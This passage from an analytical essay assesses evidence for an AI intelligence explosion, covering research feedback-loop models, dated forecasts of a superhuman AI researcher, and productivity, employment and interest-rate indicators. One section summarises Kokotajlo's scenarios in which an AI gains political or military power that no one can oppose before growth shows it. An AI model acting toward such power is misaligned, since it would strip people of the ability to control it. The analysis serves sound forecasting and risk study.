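Suppose *T* is 100. Improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company can afford larger training runs. Automated researchers might then discover much better algorithms years before anyone had the chips to benefit from them. Real algorithms are probably less extreme, but training compute has never stopped growing, so we can't tell from the historical record how fast software would improve if it did.

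Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose the cost of training is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would only double overall efficiency. Some algorithms are also close to the limit of how efficient they can be. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so early gains could be dramatic and then stall on work that is harder to verify. AI could then speed up its own research without improving as much at the work needed in the wider economy.

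Data is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will not have enough text to support even the current rate of progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' view that automated researchers will generate their own training data and learning environments. This is plausible in coding and AI research, where a computer can quickly test each attempt, but less so in biology, where tests can be slow and costly.

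*r* could be higher than the estimates suggest. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, which refines a model after its main training run, and in the software that lets models use tools. They also don't account for differences in researchers' quality, and one brilliant AI researcher might find things that no number of mediocre ones would. Whitfill and Cunningham don't consider the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

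### How long each round of improvement takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that most models neglect the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. In a simple example from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985, AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, and the next three. If this pattern continued, the doubling times would add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite.

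Ord proves that this kind of runaway growth is possible only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. If every round takes at least, say, a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and growth stays finite however large the gain from each round. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default outcome of a strong feedback loop.

The doublings in the table would hit this limit well before anything became infinite. The ninth doubling takes two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. To maintain that pace, each new model would have to be at least 64 times better than the last, unless the company could keep improving existing models without retraining them from the start. The sixth premise may therefore fail even if the three links hold. Progress could reach several times today's pace and then stop accelerating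 because training takes time.

### Five dates for a superhuman AI researcher

The seventh premise is about when AI will take over the research. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, use several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's figures | February 2027 (median) | Automation feeds back into progress |
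| Research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues in a straight line |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The recent trend in automated tasks continues |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | The uplift that staff report grows exponentially |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The two dates for this method differ only in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters.

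The dates span about sixteen months, mainly because the methods make different assumptions about how AI's contribution will grow. The February date comes from the only method in the table that includes feedback. That method also usually starts with a higher level of research taste, with AI's taste already equal to a median researcher's in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also require the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its dates become later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly than in most runs that match only the November figure. The method based on uplift per index point gives July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, and December if the staff's reports are accurate. The latest date assumes that uplift grows by a constant percentage, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too cautious, though the staff's reports may be too optimistic.

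The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it seems, because they all depend heavily on figures from Anthropic. Some of those figures measure much the same thing, so an error in one would probably affect several dates. A simpler version of the AI Futures Model, which Thomas Kwa described in a note for METR in February, before METR's investigation, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That milestone is defined differently, but most of the five-year gap probably comes from the new evidence about Anthropic.

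Four of the five methods leave out feedback, so someone who doubts that an explosion will happen could still accept a date in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model of Davidson's that gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a superhuman researcher in 2027. That model assumes that software progress will feed on itself, so its results can't be evidence for that assumption.

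### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but argues that companies have kept up the pace only by using exponentially more resources. Figures in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues support this. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading companies have recently grown two- to threefold. A straight line on a capability chart therefore does not show the enormous growth in the compute and staff behind it.

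This growth can't continue indefinitely. Chips need electricity and capital, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the United States has cancelled $85 billion of data-centre projects in three years. If the supply of chips grows more slowly while ideas get harder to find, AI may have to do much more of the research just to keep progress at its present rate. Progress could then fail to accelerate even if AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments.

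Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar result under cautious assumptions. If Anthropic's uplift was 2 in the spring instead of 4, each index point added about 4% to labour. If labour also counts for half of research effort, the loop's strength was about 0.14, and it would have had to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself.

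Naam published this in September, before METR's report, and also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's figures weaken his case but don't refute it. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by a quarter at most. A 1.7-fold speed-up needs a strength of at least 0.4, so the loop would need to be at most two and a half times stronger. If Tadepalli is right that AI deserves only 44% of the credit, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.4-fold and the strength is about 0.3, not far above Naam's range. Either way, the loop could be too weak to sustain itself. But Naam's estimate describes research that people still direct, so it doesn't show what would happen after full automation.

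Some people think the dispute matters less than it seems. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the discussion of AI safety should centre on an explosion. In the first version of his post, Davidson estimated that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated further. Even then, governments would have far less time to prepare.

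### What the next year could show

If AI research is feeding on itself, Anthropic's index should rise by more than 29 points a year in the first half of 2027 and faster still in the second half, without faster growth in chips. A steady 29 points a year would fit a loop that raised the pace once and then stopped raising it. A fall back towards 15 would suggest that the speed-up came from a run of easy gains. Two more half-years of rising pace would not prove that the loop can sustain itself, because its strength could be growing but still below 1. Direct evidence that one more index point makes research at least 15% more productive would be more convincing, especially if the gain covered whole projects and not just coding.

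A slowdown in the supply of chips would be an unusually good test. If a company's computing power grew more slowly for six months but its models kept improving at the new pace, AI labour would be making up for the missing chips, and the arguments about experiment compute and large-scale algorithms would be much weaker. If progress slowed along with the growth in computing power, Naam's view would be more plausible. An observer would have to allow for a delay, since models released in those months would partly reflect earlier experiments.

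Companies could test the second link without waiting for a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some teams more research labour and others more chips for experiments. Using AI labour instead of additional staff would make the trial cheaper. If teams with twice the labour but no more chips made nearly as much progress as teams with twice as much of both, bottlenecks would look weak. If the teams with only more labour made barely more progress than teams with neither, an explosion through software alone would look unlikely.

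The time between models would help test the sixth premise. A company that went from a major internal model every few months to one every few weeks, with equally large gains each time, would be shortening its rounds in the way an explosion requires. If training runs still took three months at the end of 2027, progress could be very fast, but sustaining the acceleration for long would be hard.

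## Growth, productivity and employment statistics

If AI speeds up its own research, the effects should eventually reach output, productivity and employment. Governments measure all three regularly, and AI companies don't control when the figures are published. But the figures arrive late, and many things besides AI affect them.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) proposed six tests of whether the economy was nearing a "singularity", after which better computers and AI make growth rise rapidly. The tests come from a simple model in which firms produce goods with labour, which grows slowly, and with computers and software, which improve quickly. If this capital can easily replace labour, firms rely on it more and more. They can also use part of their output to build more capital, but not to make more workers, so growth keeps accelerating.

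| Test | Why it would point to a singularity |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Otherwise a shortage of workers holds growth back |
| Productivity growth is rising | This is the acceleration itself |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines and software do more of the work, so their owners earn more of the income |
| Capital is growing faster than output, by a widening margin | Firms are accumulating ever more machines |
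| Computers and software are a growing share of all capital | The fastest-improving kind of capital is taking over |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | An acceleration may have begun without appearing in the figures |

The first test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. If it is, firms respond to a 10% fall in the cost of capital relative to wages by raising their ratio of capital to labour by more than 10%, and capital's share of income rises. If it is below 1, workers' share of income rises as computers get cheaper, and economic growth slows towards a rate limited by the labour force.

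Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". Productivity growth was slowing. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity looked about a century away.

### How Stanford's tracker judges each series

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this approach with twelve American indicators, called the Transformation Tracker. The lab kept the tests for productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the test of how easily capital replaces labour because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It left out unrecorded productivity growth for a similar reason but plans to add it later.

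The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output as a test, but for a different reason. A take-off could move the ratio in either direction. Early on, firms might pile up chips and buildings before output responded, which would raise it. Later, each unit of capital might produce far more than before, which would lower it.

The lab added growth in output and in output per hour, two measures of energy use, and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer. It also added a "network-adjusted" capital share, which is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If the figure reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making them with no paid human work at any stage.

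The tracker compares each series with what might have happened without a transformation. The lab first converts shares to a scale with no upper or lower limit, using ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) for a share *p*. It then fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the line tend to last. It generates many artificial histories from this model and fits a new line to each to account for uncertainty about the original line. For each history, it then simulates the years after 2019 as variation around the line's value in 2010, as if the trend had stopped that year.

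Finally, the lab compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
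|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; labour productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; total energy consumption |
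| Contradictory (0) | None |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in its tracker's July readings. It describes the updates as monthly, but the tracker still showed the July date in late August. Little had changed since the May reading in the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which had the same number of strong indicators, one fewer mild and one more neutral.

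### How often the tracker would raise a false alarm

By design, each indicator should have a 5% chance of a strong reading when nothing unusual is happening. If the twelve series were independent, the chance of two or more strong readings without a take-off would be

1 − 0.95^12 − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95^11 ≈ 0.12

A 12% chance of a false alarm is too high for two strong readings to be convincing. The mild readings seem to make the result more surprising, because each series has a 20% chance of giving a mild or strong reading, and the chance that six or more of the twelve would do so is only about 2%.

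But the series are not independent. Both measures of productivity growth are calculated from output growth, software appears in two of the three measures of information capital, and power stations account for much of the country's energy consumption. Suppose the twelve series were six pairs of identical ones. A single unusual pair would then produce two strong readings, raising the chance of a false alarm from 12% to 26%. The chance of six mild or strong readings would rise from 2% to 10%. If all twelve series were identical, however, the chance of at least two strong readings would fall to 5%, so correcting the calculation requires knowing how closely the series move together.

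The choice of 2010 as the baseline matters even more. If an indicator had risen by 0.1 a year since 1997 and continued at that pace, by 2026 it would be 1.6 above its 2010 level. If ordinary variation rarely took it more than 0.8 above that level, the tracker would report strong evidence even though nothing had sped up. The lab did this deliberately because it wanted persistent trends to count. According to its notes, both of the strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. They could therefore have reached the same category even if chatbots had never been invented, so the true chance of a false alarm for these two series is much higher than 5%.

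### What one quarter of productivity data can show

After the tracker's July reading, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put third-quarter growth in output per hour at American businesses outside farming at 4.9%, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. The bureau's first estimate had been 3.6%.

Both figures are annualised, so they show how much growth a full year would bring if every quarter matched this one. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% during the quarter itself, compared with 0.9% in the first estimate. A revision of about 0.3% of output therefore raised the headline figure by 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the revision came from output, since the estimate of hours worked barely changed. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that the government had already raised its estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%.

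Productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, up from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, a smaller change than in the quarterly rate. Because one quarter grew at an annualized rate of 4.9%, the other three averaged only about 1.6%. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

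Quarterly GDP growth is just as erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, charts annualised rates that went from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% in the next quarter and back to 0.2% by the end of the year. If quarterly growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, an observer would need about four years of data to be reasonably sure that the average had risen by 1 point. A rise of 10 points would be obvious within a quarter or two. Output statistics can therefore confirm an explosive take-off soon after it reaches the economy, but they can take years to show that a gradual one has begun.

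An observer can also find support for almost any view by choosing among industries. In the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 5.0% at non-financial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing. As with thresholds, an observer should choose which series to use before the data arrive.

Even if productivity rose lastingly, the cause would still have to be identified. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were present before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), also saw no effect in the national figures at first, but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. Both analyses were done before the third-quarter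 data were available.

Productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction. Suppose that 90% of working hours produce $70 of output each and the other 10% produce $30. If a tenth of the less productive hours disappear, average output per hour rises by about 0.6%, even though no worker produces more per hour than before.

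### Growth from building data centres and growth from using AI

AI adds to GDP in two ways. Companies spend money on data centres, chips and power stations, and the firms that use the finished systems may produce more with the same staff. Growth from the spending depends on continued construction, and only growth from higher output per worker shows that AI is doing more of the economy's work.

So far, the statistics show investment in AI much more clearly than gains from using it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) gives first estimates for the quarter of 12.7% growth in business investment and 37.4% growth in investment in information-processing equipment. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes almost all of the growth in investment to AI, and reports that AI also lifted consumer spending because people whose shares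 had gained value spent more. Growth of this kind can occur without any improvement in how people work.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, which changes its effect on GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $70 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $70 billion, so GDP rises by only $30 billion. The accounts subtract imports because GDP measures only what a country produces.

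This offset was large in the third quarter. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated from the revised data in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that the effects of AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) had used the first estimate to show that the main change from the previous quarter was an increase in inventories, or goods that firms had produced but not sold. An observer who saw equipment investment grow by 37.4% and GDP by 3.4% might easily have attributed the GDP growth to the investment.

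These calculations are approximate because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. These categories also include ordinary office computers and other spending unrelated to AI. The paper finds a meaningful contribution to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but it varied considerably from quarter to quarter.

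A high level of construction adds little to growth unless it keeps rising. In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, estimate that spending on data centres and factories for computing equipment reached 0.8% of American GDP. If this share rose to 1.2% in a year, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. If it then stayed at 1.2%, the spending would grow only as fast as GDP and add almost nothing to growth. The researchers describe the effects of this spending as already large, and consider AI's effects on productivity potentially more important but much less certain, with a median estimate of about half a percentage point a year.

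A construction boom would accompany most kinds of take-off, because AI companies would need more chips. It would also happen if investors wrongly expected a take-off, so it is weak evidence of one. A better sign would be faster productivity growth in industries that use AI but do not build it. Soto and colleagues found somewhat higher productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and professional services. But the trends in all the groups they compared had been fairly consistent over time, whereas the most exposed industries would have pulled further ahead if AI had begun to transform them.

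### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses payroll records from ADP, which handles payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

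From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Base pay hardly changed, and the gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

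Such an effect can be serious for the workers affected and still be too small to notice in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7.4% of employment in a similar ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore amount to about 0.9% of all employment in the sample over three and a half years. Over the same period, total employment in the study grew about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses.

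There are good reasons to suspect that AI caused the declines in employment. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to help them do the tasks themselves. The gap remained after excluding technology companies and allowing for rising interest rates and remote work.

But exposed occupations also tend to employ graduates, and when the researchers allowed for education, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove the effect of something other than AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of education, but it may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. It is therefore better to treat the two figures as a range.

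The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, and the remaining 17 or so took the most exposed occupations below their relative position before the pandemic.

The most important doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The confidence interval for the survey figure runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point lead for the most exposed group, so the survey is consistent with no gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces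 the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Part of the discrepancy comes from a change in how the government weights its survey.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute a similar decline in American hiring to remote work. Aldasoro and colleagues found that employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in exposed industries over two years, but they measured exposure by the share of data scientists on the staff, so the difference could also reflect a slump in technology hiring.

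Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show that a take-off had begun. The gap grew by about 5.6 points a year from November 2022 to July 2025, when it reached 15%. It then grew by 4 points in eleven months, or about 4.4 points a year. It therefore widened no faster than before, while METR's time horizons and Anthropic's index both rose rapidly.

### Slow adoption and unrecorded benefits

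One reason for such a weak response is that many firms barely use AI, though surveys disagree about how many. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* (American Action Forum) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% of businesses used AI. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a lower figure than one that gives large firms more weight. None of these percentages measures how much work the AI does. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow", and that measured productivity gains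 were smaller than the gains executives thought they had made.

The Economist breaks the effect on national productivity into how many people use AI, how intensively they use it and how much it improves each task. The Economist cites an estimate that the share of American workers using it rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025. Suppose that each user spends a tenth of working hours on tasks with AI and gets 25% more done in those hours. The extra users would then raise national productivity by

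0.10 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0025

or a quarter of a percentage point. That would be a large economic gain, but the revision to a single quarter's figures can easily hide it. If everyone used AI for half of their work, the same improvement per task would raise productivity by 12.5%.

The early dip in productivity that Matthew Barnett expected while firms reorganise is part of what economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm takes ten of its hundred employees off their usual work to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but national accounts mostly omit investments of this kind. When the ten employees return and everyone becomes 15% more productive than at the start, measured productivity rises from 90% to 115% of its original level, an increase of 28%.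 Measured productivity therefore understates the improvement at first and later overstates its speed. If much better AI arrives every few months, firms may start another redesign before they have finished the last, and the understatement could continue for years.

Some benefits of AI may never appear in GDP. If someone who used to pay a lawyer $300 for a simple contract now gets an equally good one from a $20 subscription, recorded spending falls by $280. Statisticians can correct for this only if they recognise the change as a fall in the price of legal work. Soto and colleagues note that this is difficult in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. National accounts also value the research that AI companies do for themselves mainly by its cost, so if AI made a laboratory's research ten times more productive on the same budget, recorded investment in research would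 hardly change. The early part of an intelligence explosion could therefore be almost absent from the accounts.

Only so much growth can stay hidden in this way. When AI makes something that other businesses buy, such as software or engineering advice, any unrecorded improvement should help those businesses produce more and so raise their measured productivity, even if statisticians credit the gain to the wrong industry. Free chatbots could give consumers large unrecorded benefits, but factories, hospitals and shops could not all become much more productive without a visible rise in output.

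### Kokotajlo's case against GDP and the reply

Kokotajlo objects to waiting for growth figures and is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point and faster growth might require different AI abilities, and might take different amounts of time to arrive once AI has those abilities. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that anyone who expects them to happen at the same time has to explain why.

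He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Political or military skill might be easier to build into an AI than the full range of skills needed to speed up the economy. Firms won't use an AI to automate millions of jobs until it is cheaper than human workers, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one that could win it power. Raising world output requires designing new products and building factories to make them, which can take longer than a war or a political campaign. Governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

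Faster AI research could make the gap larger. If AI companies develop far better systems while other firms are still installing the old ones, several generations of AI could arrive before the first visibly affects output. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Soon no one can effectively oppose the AI, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this would count as a slow take-off under Christiano's test.

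Kokotajlo calls these arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years later. His scenarios show that steady GDP growth can't rule out a dangerous take-off, but not that growth would usually stay steady during a take-off.

One reply, which Kokotajlo reports hearing, is that if AI were about to transform the economy within a few years, it should already be adding at least a little to growth. Delays can explain why the statistics are normal, but normal statistics are still not evidence for a take-off. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a take-off that would already have changed the statistics, 10% to one still hidden inside AI companies, and 80% to neither. If every statistic then stays normal, the first possibility is ruled out. The chance of a hidden take-off rises slightly, to 11%, but the total chance of a take-off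 falls from 20% to 11%.

A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a similar view of Nordhaus's tests. The commenter accepted them as evidence against a singularity soon, and on economic arguments alone would probably have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon.

The reply becomes stronger over time, provided that people who expect a take-off say in advance how long the delay should be. Someone who thinks a take-off began in late 2025 could reasonably expect normal GDP growth throughout 2026. If they also expect firms to adopt AI within two years, productivity should be growing clearly faster in finance and professional services than in less exposed industries by the end of 2027. If it is not, either the take-off has not happened or adoption is slower than they thought.

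## Interest rates, share prices and AI company revenue

Output statistics describe the recent past, but the interest rate on a 30-year loan depends on what lenders and borrowers expect over the next 30 years. If traders expected a take-off, rates might change long before GDP did. Share prices also depend on expectations, while AI companies' revenue measures what customers already pay for AI.

### Why expecting a take-off should raise interest rates

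Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if traders expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether traders thought the AI would make everyone rich or kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Either way they lend less and try to borrow more, which pushes rates up. In its simplest form the relationship is

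real rate = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *d*

Here *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption, and *d* is the yearly risk that everyone dies. *θ* measures how much people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if *θ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *θ* is 2.

Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1. With no risk of extinction, 2% growth then gives a real rate of 3%, and 10% growth gives 11%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one point to either figure. The result depends heavily on *θ*, which economists have not pinned down:

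| Expected growth | *θ* = 0.5 | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% a year | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% a year | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues used never went above 5%.

### How likely a take-off today's rates allow

The table assumes that everyone is certain about future growth. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because a bond's payment is worth most in the futures where people stay relatively poor. Suppose traders give equal chances to 2% and 10% growth over the next ten years. Average growth is 6%, which would give a rate of 7% if it were certain. But the payment is worth about 2.2 times as much to people in the slow-growth future as in the fast-growth one, so traders will pay more for the bond today, and the ten-year rate falls to 6.2%.

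Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
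| 50% within five years | 13 points |

In the last two rows, the rise is almost the same as the yearly chance of arrival (a 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year). This is because after a few years of 30% growth, people would be so rich that the payment from an old bond would be worth almost as little to them as if they were dead. The model's rate therefore hardly depends on how dangerous traders think the AI is. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

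At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues concluded that traders gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026), Halperin said the rate had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but not historically unusual. Halperin thought the rate was still too low for traders to be strongly expecting 30% growth soon, but they could be expecting growth to rise from 2 or 3% to 5%. That expectation would be hard to detect because rates had already risen by 3 or 4 percentage points since the pandemic, probably due to monetary policy.

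By the same arithmetic, with *θ* at 1, a 50% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% in three years' time would raise the ten-year real rate by about 5.6 percentage points. A 10% chance would raise it by only 0.9 points, and rates often move that much for ordinary reasons. Rates can therefore show that the investors with most of the money aren't betting on such a jump, but they can't show whether investors see a 10% chance of one or none.

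### What past rates and growth show

Chow and colleagues compared real rates on inflation-protected government bonds with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years in the United States and Britain, and over ten years in Australia and Canada. Growth was generally faster after high rates than after low ones. Given the American rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, a line fitted to the ten-year data predicts growth of 2.6% a year. But the American data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only two full non-overlapping decades. Rates and growth also change slowly, and two slow-moving series can easily seem related by chance.

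Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used a larger dataset of professional forecasts of ten-year growth and inflation in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about 0.5. At that average, going from 2% to 10% growth would raise rates by about 4 points instead of 8. The direction agrees with the theory, but changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates. The researchers also excluded cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, so a rise of 8 points is far outside the range they studied. Their planned test of cause and effect, using news about patents, was still in progress in the November 2023 draft.

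Evidence suggests that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results come from individuals, and nobody has seen how interest rates respond when a whole society expects to die soon.

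### Whether traders know enough and can profit in time

Low interest rates are evidence against a take-off only if the investors whose trades set them are well informed. Chow and colleagues think they usually are, and cite the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. The government kept the bomb's ingredients secret, but the economist Armen Alchian worked out that one was lithium because the share price of lithium producers had risen 461%. However, some people already knew the bomb's ingredients, whereas nobody yet knows whether AI will raise growth to 30%. Employees of AI companies who have seen unreleased models also control little of the money in the bond market.

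The obvious way to profit from an expected take-off is to bet that bond prices will fall, since bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues describe a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds that would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by 3 percentage points. They estimate that if rates ought to be 3 percentage points higher, traders could make at least $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds.

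The bet pays off only if other traders change their minds while money is still useful. If AI kills everyone with little warning, the trader has no time to collect, and if it suddenly brings abundance, the winnings are worth little. A slower take-off would leave time to collect, but the trader has to keep the bet open until then. If rates first fell by one point, the same fund would gain about 20%, and someone who had bet against it with borrowed money might have to abandon the bet years before being proved right. Chow and colleagues acknowledge these risks but doubt that they could keep prices wrong for long, because it would be enough for other traders to notice shortly before the take-off.

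A person who expects to be rich or dead can also profit without anyone else changing their mind, by borrowing cheaply now and spending the money. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at anything like the government's rate, so such borrowing is unlikely to move the market much.

### How AI could lower rates instead

Even if traders expect a take-off, rates may not rise. Decker (2025) points out in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that growth partly consists of better and entirely new goods. If AI medicine could add decades to someone's life in 2040, a dollar might be worth more then than it is now, and people would want to save for it.

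Uncertainty about growth also makes people save more, so the standard formula for the real interest rate subtracts half of *θ*² times the variance of growth. If *θ* is 2 and the typical error in predicting a year's growth rises from 2 points to 10, the real rate falls by about 1.9 points, which would cancel the effect of almost one extra point of expected growth.

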